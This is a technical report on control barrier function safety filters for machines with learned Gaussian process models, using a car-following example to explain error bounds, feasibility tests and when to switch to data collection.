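# Detecting When a Safety Filter Has No Safe Input Under Model Uncertainty, and Switching to Data Collection

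## What a safety filter is and how it runs out of safe inputs

A safety filter is a program that sits between a machine's controller and its motors or brakes. The nominal controller proposes a command to carry out the task. The filter passes the command through if it is provably safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that is. The filter does not depend on how the controller works. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as a way to add guarantees to any control law, including a learned policy.

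The proof of safety depends on a model of how the machine responds to commands. If engineers learned that model from data, the filter must include a margin for the model's error, and that margin can grow until no command passes the check.

### The filter when the model is exact

Most work on these filters treats machines whose dynamics have the control-affine form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (such as positions and speeds), u is the input (such as a force or torque), f is the drift (how the state changes when the input is zero), and g sets how strongly the input acts. The input's effect is proportional to its size, as in many mechanical systems.

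The designer describes the safe states with a smooth function h that is non-negative on the safe set and zero on its boundary. The aim is forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Checking only that the current state is in the set is not enough, because a car one metre behind a lorry and closing fast has not hit it yet but may be unable to stop in time.

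Nagumo found the basic test in the 1940s. A set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on its boundary. That test says nothing about the interior, and a controller built on it alone would act only at the last moment. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the modern version, which extends the test to the whole set. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some allowed input u satisfies

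ḣ(x,u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, L_f h is the part of ḣ due to drift, and L_g h is the change in ḣ per unit of input. The rate function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly deep inside the set but cannot fall at all on the boundary. For example, if α(h) = h per second, a 20 m margin can shrink at up to 20 m/s and a 1 m margin at up to 1 m/s, so the margin never reaches zero.

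Ames and colleagues state the theorem that makes this useful. If h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any controller that meets the condition and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the set forward invariant. It also steers the machine back if noise knocks it out. The filter is then a small optimisation problem, solved afresh at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_nom(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

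where u_nom is the nominal controller's command. This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic cost and a linear constraint, and computers solve it fast. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, cite controllers of this type running at 200 Hz to 1 kHz on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

### The running example: a car following another car

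The same 2016 paper contains the cruise-control problem that much of the later literature reuses. A car with speed v follows another at a gap z:

dv/dt = (u − F(v))/m, dz/dt = v₀ − v.

The input u is the wheel force in newtons, negative for braking. The mass is m, the front car's speed is v₀, and the resistance is F(v) = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v². The barrier function is h = z − 1.8v, so h ≥ 0 means the headway is at least 1.8 seconds. The 1.8 comes from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h.

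*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test the effect of model error. The front car drives at a constant 14 m/s, the following car's desired speed is 24 m/s, and the controller's model has half the true mass and half the true resistance. The last two rows below follow from the equations.

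| | Assumed model | True car |
|---|---|---|
| Mass m | 1,650 kg | 3,300 kg |
| f₀, f₁, f₂ (SI units) | 0.1, 5, 0.25 | 0.2, 10, 0.5 |
| Resistance at 24 m/s | 264 N | 528 N |
| Force needed at 24 m/s when h = 0 | −8,900 N | −17,800 N |

The last row comes from the barrier's rate of change,

ḣ = v₀ − v + 1.8(F(v) − u)/m.

At 24 m/s on the boundary, the gap closes at 10 m/s, so the car must slow at 10/1.8 ≈ 5.6 m/s² to hold h at zero. A filter that uses the assumed mass applies 8,900 N of braking. Under the assumed model this force would keep h constant, but on the true car h falls at almost 5 m/s. In the simulation by Castañeda and colleagues, a controller with the barrier constraint computed from the assumed model broke the headway rule after about 7 seconds.

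Two details matter for reproducing the example. Castañeda and colleagues print the 1/m term of g in the row for the gap, which would mean that wheel force changes the gap directly. The term belongs in the row for the speed, as in the 2016 original. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same car, but with a true mass of 1,650 kg and no prior model, so its results are not directly comparable.

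### Allowing for the error of a learned model

Gaussian process (GP) regression fits an unknown function to data and attaches a standard deviation to every prediction. The engineer first chooses a kernel k(x,x′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two points should resemble each other. Usually the resemblance fades with distance. Given noisy measurements y at N points, the prediction at a new point x* has mean and variance

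μ = k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y and σ² = k(x*,x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*.

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points, k* holds those between the new point and the data, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(x*,x*) and drops as relevant data accumulate. The variance does not depend on the measured values y, so for a fixed kernel a designer can compute, before taking a measurement, how much it will reduce the uncertainty. The kernel is the weak point, and Schoellig and colleagues show an example in which badly chosen kernel settings bias the mean and make the uncertainty band too narrow.

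Methods differ in what they learn. Castañeda and colleagues fit only the error in ḣ, a single number, on top of the assumed model. Capone and colleagues fit every component of the dynamics, starting from zero rather than from an assumed model. Both methods give a predicted rate of change μ(x,u) for h and a standard deviation σ(x,u). A confidence multiplier β scales σ so that the true ḣ lies between a pessimistic bound, μ − βσ, and an optimistic bound, μ + βσ, with a stated probability, which is 95 per cent in the Castañeda simulations.

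The robust filter puts the pessimistic bound where the unknown rate stood:

minimise ‖u − u_nom(x)‖² subject to μ(x,u) − βσ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Any input that passes this check also passes the original one with the stated probability. Capone and colleagues add a small positive margin to the right-hand side, so that the system is still some distance from the boundary when the filter fails.

### From a half-plane to a cone

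With an exact model, the constraint is linear in u. If L_g h is not zero, the commands that satisfy it form a half-line for one input and a half-plane for two. Both are unbounded, so a large enough command in the right direction satisfies the constraint. If L_g h is zero, the definition of a CBF ensures that the drift alone satisfies it.

The learned model changes the shape. Castañeda and colleagues and Capone and colleagues both use a kernel that copies the control-affine structure, with one part for f and another for g that the inputs multiply. The mean μ is then linear in u, and the variance σ² is quadratic in u. For a single input, and leaving out a cross term that does not affect the argument, the constraint reads

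β√(s_f² + s_g²u²) ≤ μ(x,u) + α(h(x)),

where s_f is the uncertainty about drift and s_g the actuation uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about the input's effect. The left side is the length of a vector and the right side is linear, which makes this a second-order cone constraint and the filter a second-order cone program (SOCP).

Plotted against u, the left side is a bowl-shaped curve. It never drops below βs_f, and its steepness approaches βs_g as u grows in either direction. The right side is a straight line, and the filter has a safe input only where the line lies on or above the curve. A line steeper than βs_g must eventually reach the curve, while a shallower one may stay below it for every u.

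As an invented example for the car, suppose the model's best estimate is that each extra 1,000 N of braking raises ḣ by 1.1 m/s, roughly right for 1,650 kg, and that βs_g is 1.5 m/s per 1,000 N. Under strong braking, each further 1,000 N then adds 1.1 to the prediction and about 1.5 to the allowance for error, so the pessimistic bound falls by about 0.4. If neither coasting nor gentle braking satisfies the constraint, no input does, and the filter is infeasible. Castañeda and colleagues stress that, unlike in the quadratic program, a single hard cone constraint is enough to leave the problem without a solution, and they derive exact conditions for when this happens.

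### Why a car that has never braked cannot certify braking

In the example, the problem comes entirely from actuation uncertainty. Mass and resistance are both off by a factor of two, so the drift term −F(v)/m is identical in the assumed model and the true car, and both slow by 0.16 m/s² when coasting at 24 m/s. The two therefore can't be distinguished from coasting data, however much is collected. Under the kernel, a measurement taken at u = 0 has no correlation with the g term, so it leaves that term's variance at the prior value.

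Ordinary cruising is little better for estimating the effect of braking. At a steady 24 m/s, the true car needs 528 N at the wheels, while emergency braking requires 17,800 N in the opposite direction. Extrapolating from cruising to emergency braking multiplies any error in the estimated effect of force more than thirtyfold. Hard acceleration would help because a control-affine model has one coefficient for throttle and brake, but only if the two behave alike. A machine with several inputs has no such shortcut, since varying one input can leave the effect of another unmeasured.

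*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is dangerous. While the road is clear, the safety constraint is inactive, so all the data come from the nominal controller's commands. The filter appears to work because h is large and coasting passes the check. When the gap closes, braking becomes the only way to stay safe, but it is the input with the least data.

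### Input limits and invalid barriers

Model uncertainty is one of three causes of an empty set of safe inputs. Input limits are another, and they can empty the set even when the model is perfect. Ames and colleagues cap braking at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.45 m/s², for comfort. Ignoring resistance, braking at that cap raises ḣ by 1.8 × 2.45 ≈ 4.4 m/s. So a car on the boundary that is closing at more than 4.4 m/s has no allowed input that meets the constraint, and the car in the example closes at 10 m/s. They fixed this by using a different barrier function that reserves enough distance to brake within the cap.

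The third cause is a barrier function that is not valid for the true system. Suppose the designer computes that reserved distance for a mass of 1,650 kg, and the brakes can deliver only the 4,050 N that this mass requires. The true car then slows at about 1.2 m/s², half the planned rate, and cannot stay safe from some states inside the supposedly safe set. A cruder mistake is to use a fixed gap of ten metres, h = z − 10. Its rate of change is v₀ − v, which does not depend directly on the wheel force, so no force meets the condition when the gap is small and the closing speed is high. Valid barriers are hard to find, and Schoellig and colleagues note that nobody has automated their construction for general nonlinear systems.

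The solver returns "infeasible" in all three cases, but data reduce only the uncertainty. More measurements may reveal that the brakes are weak or the barrier is wrong, but they can't fix either problem. Published guarantees tend to rule out these two causes by assumption. Castañeda and colleagues put no limit on the wheel force and assume that h is a CBF for the true car. Capone and colleagues allow bounded inputs but assume that at every state some allowed input satisfies the true constraint by a fixed margin. In a real system, that assumption is worth checking before looking at the learning algorithm.

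### Backup controller or data

The set of inputs that the filter can certify as safe can become empty before the system becomes unsafe, which gives an early warning. In their 2021 simulations, Castañeda and colleagues ended each training run as soon as the robust filter became infeasible or the car became unsafe, and infeasibility always came first. Unlike a simulation, a car on the road can't end the run at that point, because it has to apply some force to its wheels in the next instant, whether or not the filter can certify that force as safe.

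According to Capone and colleagues, most earlier work handles the moment when a filter has no safe input by assuming a backup controller that is already known to keep the system safe. This is a good solution when such a controller exists, but someone must first establish that it works. For example, braking at full force can serve as a backup only if its effect on this car at this gap is already known.

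The alternative is to collect the missing data while driving. This requires less prior knowledge, but timing matters more because the measurements must restore a safe input before the car reaches the boundary. The 2022 method of Castañeda and colleagues collects data early, by braking briefly while the road is still clear. Capone and colleagues wait until the filter is about to lose its last certified input, then apply the input with the highest optimistic bound.

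## Setting bounds on the model's error

The robust filter subtracts βσ from the predicted rate of change of h, so its safety claim depends on the choice of β. Setting β = 2 gives roughly 95 per cent coverage only for a single state and input picked in advance. The filter searches over all inputs at every state the machine visits, and it tends to choose inputs for which the model overestimates ḣ. The bound therefore has to be uniform, meaning that it holds for all states and inputs at once.

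With β = 2 and a correct model, the pessimistic bound holds at a given point with probability 97.7 per cent. But if a drive passes through 20 regions where the model's errors are independent, the bound holds in all of them with probability only 63 per cent.

No finite data set can give a uniform bound by itself, because the unknown function could take any value between the measurements. The designer has to assume something about the function, and the literature on safety filters mostly uses one of two assumptions.

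### A known norm in the kernel's function space

Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm that measures how complicated each function in the space is. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm by splitting a function into the kernel's basic waves φ_j, so that f = Σ w_jφ_j. Then

‖f‖² = Σ w_j²/λ_j,

where λ_j is the weight the kernel gives to wave j. Smooth kernels give fast waves tiny weights, so a function that wiggles quickly has a large norm.

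Castañeda and colleagues assume that the error in ḣ has a norm of at most η, a known number, and that the measurement noise averages zero and never exceeds σₙ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction is then within βσ of the truth at every state, for every input in a bounded set and after any number N of measurements, where

β² = 2η² + 300κ ln³((N+1)/δ).

Capone and colleagues assume a norm bound B_i for each of the n components of the dynamics. Their noise may be unbounded, but its tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's with scale σ_i. Their multiplier is

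β_N = max_i [B_i + σ_i√(2(γ_{i,N} + 1 + ln(n/δ)))].

They also multiply by a bound on the slope of h, which converts an error in the dynamics into an error in ḣ.

The symbols κ and γ stand for the same quantity, the maximum information gain. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) defines the information gain of a set of measurements as the mutual information between them and the unknown function. For a GP it equals

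½ ln det(I + σₙ⁻²K),

and the maximum is over all ways of placing N measurements. (Capone and colleagues print σₙ⁻¹ here, apparently a slip, since their proof uses σₙ⁻².) Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. One measurement gains ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3. A second at the same point raises the total only to 2.65, while a second at an unrelated point raises it to 4.6.

Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large N. A greedy search, which adds the most informative point at each step, reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the maximum. Using the greedy value directly in the formula may make β too small, so a designer should divide that value by 0.63 first.

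### What the formulas give

The car simulation by Castañeda and colleagues uses N = 189 measurements and δ = 0.05. If κ is assumed to be 5, ln(190/0.05) ≈ 8.24, its cube is about 560, and β ≈ 917. Raising the norm η from 1 to 100 only increases β to 927. The formula of Capone and colleagues gives β ≈ 5.2 for one learned function with the same δ, γ = 5 and B = σ = 1.

For the car, a strong enough braking force passes the check if the estimated effect of braking exceeds β times its standard deviation. With β = 5.2, the standard deviation must be below about 19 per cent of the estimated effect. With β = 917, it must be below about 0.1 per cent, which is hard to achieve when the car's load and tyres change. Both formulas for β are valid under their assumptions, but the one that gives 917 is much looser.

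### A Bayesian prior with Lipschitz constants

Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, avoid the norm. They assume that f and g are random draws from the GP prior and that the designer knows Lipschitz constants for them, that is, limits on how fast they change with the state. The proof lays a grid over the state space. At each grid point, the Gaussian distribution bounds the error, and the failure probabilities of all grid points add up to at most δ/2 for each function. Between grid points, the Lipschitz constants limit how far the error can grow. In this report's notation, where β multiplies the standard deviation directly, the result for f is

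|μ_f − f| ≤ β_f max(σ_f, s), β_f² = 8 ln[(2/δ) ∏_j (1 + √n r_j/(2τ))], τ = s/(L_f + L_μ + L_σ).

Here r_j is the range of state variable j, and the three L's are the Lipschitz constants of f, of the predicted mean and of the standard deviation. The formula for g has the same form. The designer chooses the floor s, and the bound stops tightening once σ falls below it. A lower floor allows a tighter bound near data but requires a finer grid, and so a larger β.

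A finer grid increases β only slightly because of the logarithm in its formula. For a car with speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, gaps from 0 to 100 m and δ = 0.05, reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises β from about 11.2 to about 12.7.

With a norm bound, the machine is fixed, and δ is the probability that noise in the data makes the error bound fail. With a Bayesian prior, the machine is also treated as a random draw, so δ averages over possible machines as well as noise. If the prior describes a fleet of cars well, a 95 per cent guarantee holds on average across the fleet, but the bound can be much more likely to fail for an unusual car.

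### Too narrow and too wide

An invented example shows the problems with error bounds that are too narrow or too wide. The car is on the boundary at 24 m/s, closing at 10 m/s, and the filter has an exact model of the drift. The filter estimates that each 1,000 N of braking raises ḣ by 1.1 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true figure for the 3,300 kg car is 0.55, almost three standard deviations lower.

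| β | Lowest effect allowed for (m/s per 1,000 N) | Braking force applied | True ḣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 13,900 N | −2.1 m/s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 19,400 N | +0.9 m/s |
| 6 | −0.1 | none certified | – |

At β = 2 the filter certifies a force that lets the car cross the boundary. A trigger based on infeasibility doesn't fire, because it uses the same faulty bound. A separate monitor can detect the error by comparing each measured ḣ with the filter's pessimistic bound, but only after the car has applied the input. At β = 6 the filter can't certify any input, although braking at 19,400 N would be safe, so the controller unnecessarily starts collecting data or hands over to a backup.

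A looser bound can therefore make a system switch more often. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) compared three bounds on a one-dimensional system with a known linear part, an unknown wavy disturbance and a limit on the input. They computed each bound from the same data and counted how many of 1,000 test states had a certified input. A standard bound published by Abbasi-Yadkori in 2013 did worst throughout. Their own bound did best when data were plentiful, and with little data it was at most 1.1 per cent behind a 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues.

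### The values that experiments use

Castañeda and colleagues don't report values for β, η or κ. Their final filter, built after 189 measurements, stayed feasible for a whole run. This would be unlikely with a β near 900, so they probably used a much smaller one. If so, the theorem does not support their stated 95 per cent. Capone and colleagues don't report β or the norm bounds for their simulations either.

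Researchers discuss this problem more openly in a related field, safe Bayesian optimization. Its SafeOpt algorithm tunes controllers by trying only settings that a GP certifies as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the theoretical bounds are often too conservative to use, so implementations set β by rule of thumb, often to 2. When the paper tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, using the correct kernel, the true function went outside the bounds in a significant proportion of cases. Some of these failures led SafeOpt to try unsafe settings. A designer can't fix this by tuning β on the real machine, because β is supposed to keep the machine safe during tuning.

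Using the theoretical formula properly requires a number for the norm, which is even harder to obtain. An engineer may know the mass of a car to within 10 per cent, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to turn such knowledge into a norm bound. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still lists finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as an open problem. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a guess that is too high makes the algorithm overcautious, and one that is too low can make it unsafe.

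Estimating the norm from data is biased low. The smallest-norm function through a set of exact measurements has norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y), and the true function's norm cannot be smaller. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tries to correct for this by extrapolating from how fast the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate, but it assumes the function can be sampled safely and without noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm with statistical guarantees and uses the result to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum. This is the most practical option so far for keeping the norm-based theory, although it replaces the assumption of a known norm with assumptions about the estimator.

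### Wrong kernels and fitted settings

All the formulas above assume the right kernel. If the function lies outside the kernel's space, the standard bounds are no longer valid, as *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes.

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that for the common squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale shorter than the true one keeps the bound valid, provided the norm bound still holds. The length-scale is the distance over which function values resemble each other. A designer who is unsure of it should therefore choose a shorter one and accept wider bounds. For other kernel mismatches of known size, the paper inflates the noise variance and the standard deviation and adds a term proportional to the size of the measured values. The width of the bound then depends on those values, so the designer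 can no longer compute it before taking the measurement.

In practice most people fit the kernel's settings to data. Capone and colleagues use 10 initial data points for this, and their theorem then treats the settings as known. This step can fail for actuation uncertainty. The part of the kernel that describes g enters only through products of inputs, so if every measurement has u = 0, the data carry no information about that part's settings, and the software returns their starting values. The prior uncertainty about braking then protects the car only if an engineer chose a large enough prior variance. Setting this variance from physical limits, such as the lightest and heaviest possible load, is safer than fitting it.

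### Probability over repeated updates

The error bound of Lederer and colleagues applies to a single data set. Each update produces a new model, whose bound can fail with probability up to δ, so after N updates all the bounds are guaranteed to hold together only with probability at least 1 − Nδ. With δ = 0.05, that guarantee falls to zero after 20 updates.

For a known number of updates, the designer can divide δ by that number. For an unlimited number, update N can get the share

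δ_N = 6δ/(π²N²),

and the shares sum to δ. Lederer and colleagues print N where N² belongs; with N the sum would be infinite. Either fix costs little. In the car example with β ≈ 11.2, planning for 1,000 updates raises β to 13.4, and the unlimited scheme reaches 15.5 at the thousandth update.

The norm-based bounds of Castañeda and Capone hold for all N at once, so they don't require dividing the failure probability across N. However, they include a term for the information gain, which grows with the data. Other parts of the system may also need a share of the failure probability. For example, *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) learns both the barrier and the drift from data, and the two failure probabilities add up.

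### Tighter bounds and set membership

Most older bounds use σ to account for both lack of data and noise in the data. Teutsch and colleagues separate the two with a bound of Bσ̃ plus a noise term, where σ̃ is the standard deviation with the noise part removed. This helps most in unexplored regions, where there is little data and therefore little noise to account for. They give versions for several kinds of noise, including noise for which only the variance is known, but in that case the multiplier grows with the square root of the number of grid points and soon makes the bound useless. The bound still requires the right kernel and a norm bound. It also assumes the measurement points are fixed in advance, whereas a switching controller chooses inputs in response to earlier noisy measurements, so the bound does not directly apply to such a controller.

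Set-membership methods drop probability altogether. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, assume hard limits on the noise and a norm bound Γ. They then ask for the largest value at a new point that any function can take while agreeing with all the data. For noise of at most w̄ per measurement, every choice of positive numbers s_i gives a valid bound μ ± βσ with

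β² = Γ² + Σ w̄²/s_i² − yᵀ(K + S)⁻¹y,

where S is the diagonal matrix of the s_i² and takes the place of the noise variance in μ and σ. Optimising over the s_i gives the tightest possible bound.

This bound suits a filter that learns online. The designer does not have to divide δ among updates, the noise may be biased or correlated, and old data may be discarded to keep the computation fast. Lahr and colleagues say the usual probabilistic bounds do not allow this discarding. A negative β² also shows that the norm bound or the noise limit is wrong. The main drawback is that the exact bound is slow to compute. On a quadrotor example, a general-purpose solver took on average 0.66 seconds to find it with 100 data points and about 300 seconds with 1,000. A filter that has to act within milliseconds would fix the s_i beforehand and accept a looser bound.

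GPs are slow on large data sets. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the GP with a finite set of sines and cosines and adds terms for the approximation error to the error bound. This method also needs a norm bound.

### Conformal prediction and ensembles

Conformal prediction works with any model, including a neural network, and needs neither a kernel nor a norm. It uses errors on held-out data to set a margin for future errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to a learned value function, which predicts how safe the system will remain if a learned safe policy takes over. They draw one state from each of n recorded runs, simulate the safe policy from that state, and record how much too high the prediction was. The margin is the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th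 smallest of these errors. The controller switches to the safe policy when the prediction for the next state is no greater than the margin.

The guarantee requires calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same population and their order carries no information. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies from one set to another, following a Beta distribution. At a nominal 95 per cent, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 2 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

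Switching breaks exchangeability because the new margin changes which states the system visits. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage that tests complete runs of the final switched controller from fresh starting states. This solves the problem for a fixed controller, but a filter that keeps learning would need new test runs after each update.

They also train several value functions and calibrate each one. The controller follows the nominal policy as long as at least one of them classifies the next state as safe. This reduces unnecessary switching, but it selects the most optimistic of several bounds. With five value functions calibrated at 95 per cent each, the individual guarantees support only 75 per cent for the selected one. A conservative filter would naturally require all five to classify the state as safe.

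*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching threshold during operation in response to prediction errors. This lets the filter adapt to changing conditions, but the guarantee covers only the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned value function rates unsafe. A car could meet that average over a month of driving even if all its errors occurred during emergency stops.

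### Checking calibration on held-out data

Whatever the source of β, a designer can test it. The steps for a filter that predicts ḣ are:

1. Set aside complete runs. Neighbouring samples from one run are nearly copies of each other, so a random split of samples makes the model look better than it is.
2. For each held-out sample, compute the score (μ − measured ḣ)/σ. A score above β means that the pessimistic bound failed. Independent sensor noise spreads the scores out, which errs on the cautious side.
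3. Count the runs with at least one failure, since the filter needs the bound to hold throughout a run. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 59 independent runs must all be free of failures.
4. Repeat the count separately for strong inputs and for states near the boundary. Hours of cruising can hide a bound that fails whenever the car brakes hard.

If the bound fails, the designer can use the conformal rule to choose a new β from the highest scores in each run, then test it on further runs. With 59 runs and δ = 0.05, the new β is the 57th smallest of those scores.

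Step 4 often exposes a shortage of data. If the car has never braked hard, the held-out runs contain no hard braking, so a perfect score on those runs is no evidence about hard braking.

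## Testing whether a certified safe input exists

Once β is fixed, one inequality determines whether the filter has a safe input at a given state, and a program can check it without relying on the solver's error message. The solver may return no input because no safe input exists or because it failed numerically. Either way, its output doesn't show whether more data would help.

Castañeda and colleagues derived the conditions in 2021 for any number of inputs. The robust filter's constraint can be written as

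a + wᵀu ≥ β√(s_f² + 2cᵀu + uᵀΣu).

The left side is the model's best estimate, where a is the estimated ḣ at zero input plus the allowance α(h), and the vector w holds the estimated effect of each input on ḣ. The square root on the right is the standard deviation of the prediction. It combines the drift uncertainty s_f, the actuation uncertainty Σ (s_g² for a single input) and the covariance c between the two errors.

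As an invented example, let the following car close at 6 m/s with h = 4 m, α(h) = h per second and no rolling resistance. Then a = −6 + 4 = −2 m/s. An estimated mass of 3,000 kg gives w = −1.8/3,000 = −6 × 10⁻⁴ m/s per newton, so each kilonewton of braking raises ḣ by 0.6 m/s. Let βs_f be 0.5 m/s and the two errors be uncorrelated. A braking force of b kilonewtons passes the check if

0.6b − 2 ≥ √(0.25 + (βs_g b)²).

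| βs_g (m/s per kN) | Certified braking force |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | none |
| 0.3 | 6,870 N or more |
| 0.1 | 4,450 N or more |
| Exact model (βs_f = βs_g = 0) | 3,330 N or more |

With βs_g = 0.3, the car has to brake about twice as hard as it would with an exact model.

### A necessary condition

A square root is never negative, so the constraint holds exactly when a + wᵀu ≥ 0 and the square of the left side is at least the square of the right. Let C be the covariance matrix of all the errors, drift first, and let ψ be the vector that stacks a and w. The squared condition is then

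[1 uᵀ] H [1 uᵀ]ᵀ ≤ 0, with H = β²C − ψψᵀ.

If H is positive definite, the left side is positive for every u and the filter is infeasible. A safe input can therefore exist only if H is not positive definite, which is equivalent to

ψᵀC⁻¹ψ ≥ β².

For one input with uncorrelated errors this becomes

(a/βs_f)² + (w/βs_g)² ≥ 1.

Each term compares an estimate with its error allowance. If the condition fails, the estimate a + wᵀu is smaller in magnitude than its error allowance for every input. Every input then fails the pessimistic check and passes the optimistic one. The case for collecting data is clearest here, because we cannot use the model to distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones.

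Passing the test proves much less, because squaring discards the sign of a + wᵀu. In the table's first row, the sum is 16 + 0.73, far above 1, yet no braking force is certified. The 16 comes from a = −2, which means only that the model predicts with high confidence that coasting violates the constraint.

### The smallest eigenvalue

The sufficient condition is that, along some direction e, the estimate can grow faster than the error allowance as the input gets larger. The estimate can grow at a rate of |wᵀe| per unit of input, while the error allowance grows at a rate approaching β√(eᵀΣe). When the first rate is larger, a large enough input along e or −e satisfies the constraint, however bad the drift is.

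Such a direction exists exactly when the matrix

F = β²Σ − wwᵀ

has a negative eigenvalue. Castañeda and colleagues call the smallest eigenvalue λ† and show that λ† < 0 guarantees feasibility. Its eigenvector e†, with the sign chosen so that wᵀe† is positive, gives a direction along which every input above some minimum size is safe. In the example with βs_g = 0.3, λ† = 0.3² − 0.6² = −0.27, the direction is braking, and the minimum size is 6,870 N. With βs_g = 0.7, λ† is +0.13.

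The size of λ† depends on units. In newtons, the −0.27 becomes −2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which a program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would treat as zero. If a machine has inputs of different kinds, such as a force and a steering angle, rescaling one of them changes both λ† and e†, although the sign of λ† stays the same. An equivalent test without this problem is

wᵀΣ⁻¹w > β²,

with Σ⁻¹w as the direction. It works because wwᵀ has rank one, so F can have at most one negative eigenvalue.

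### The exact theorem and its geometry

A filter can be feasible even if λ† is not negative. With several inputs, the bowl-shaped curve of the one-input case becomes a bowl whose walls approach a cone, and the straight line becomes a tilted plane. The certified inputs are those where the plane lies on or above the bowl.

If λ† < 0, the plane is steeper than the cone in some direction, so the set of certified inputs is unbounded. When the input is two-dimensional, the set's boundary is a hyperbola.

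If λ† > 0, the plane is shallower than the cone in every direction. It either cuts through the bowl, leaving a bounded set of certified inputs with an elliptical edge, or passes underneath. The filter is feasible exactly when the necessary condition holds and

a + wᵀu₁ ≥ 0, where u₁ = F⁻¹(aw − β²c).

If this value is negative, the plane misses the bowl and can meet only its mirror image below zero, which squaring introduced.

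If λ† = 0, the plane runs parallel to the cone in one direction. Certified inputs exist exactly when the plane passes above the cone's tip, which means a − wᵀΣ⁻¹c > 0, and they then form a region bounded by a parabola.

For one input with uncorrelated errors, let ρ = |w|/(βs_g). The filter is feasible for every a if ρ > 1, for a > 0 if ρ = 1, and otherwise only if

a ≥ βs_f√(1 − ρ²).

With βs_g = 0.7, the car needs a ≥ 0.26, or h ≥ 6.26 m at the same closing speed. At h = 7 m, the filter certifies every input from 590 N of throttle to 9,820 N of braking. It rejects harder braking because its effect is too uncertain. If the car keeps closing at 6 m/s, h falls to 6.26 m in about 0.12 seconds and the certified range disappears.

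*Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) treats feasibility without a negative λ† as undesirable because the machine may soon reach a state where it needs a strong input to stay safe, and the model has no direction in which a stronger input is reliably safer. The paper also proves that when λ† < 0, the filter is strictly feasible and, under smoothness assumptions, its output changes gradually with the state. This gives the controlled machine a well-defined trajectory, at least for a short time.

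### The ratio test for one input

With a single input, λ† = β²s_g² − w², which is negative exactly when |w| > βs_g, that is, when the estimated effect of the input is larger than the allowance for its error.

Lederer and colleagues use essentially the same test, written for the unknown function g instead of its effect on h:

μ_g / (β_g max(σ_g, s)) > 1.

Here μ_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation of g, and s is the floor in the error bound. In the systems studied, a known factor converts g into its effect on ḣ. This factor multiplies both the estimate and its uncertainty, so it cancels in their ratio.

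Because the factor cancels, the ratio test can pass even where the factor is zero and the input has no effect on ḣ. Lederer and colleagues handle this by assuming that, wherever the factor is small, the drift alone satisfies the constraint with some margin. They also assume that g is positive, so their test requires a positive μ_g, while the test on |w| accepts a confident estimate of either sign.

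Their filter also computes the error allowance differently. It bounds the drift error and the input error separately and adds the two, which gives

0.6b − 2 ≥ 0.5 + βs_g b

for the car. The required force is 8,330 N when βs_g = 0.3 and 5,000 N when it is 0.1, compared with 6,870 N and 4,450 N for the cone constraint. In return, the constraint consists of two straight lines that meet at zero input. When the ratio exceeds 1, both slope the same way, so there is a single crossing point and the filter needs only a quadratic program.

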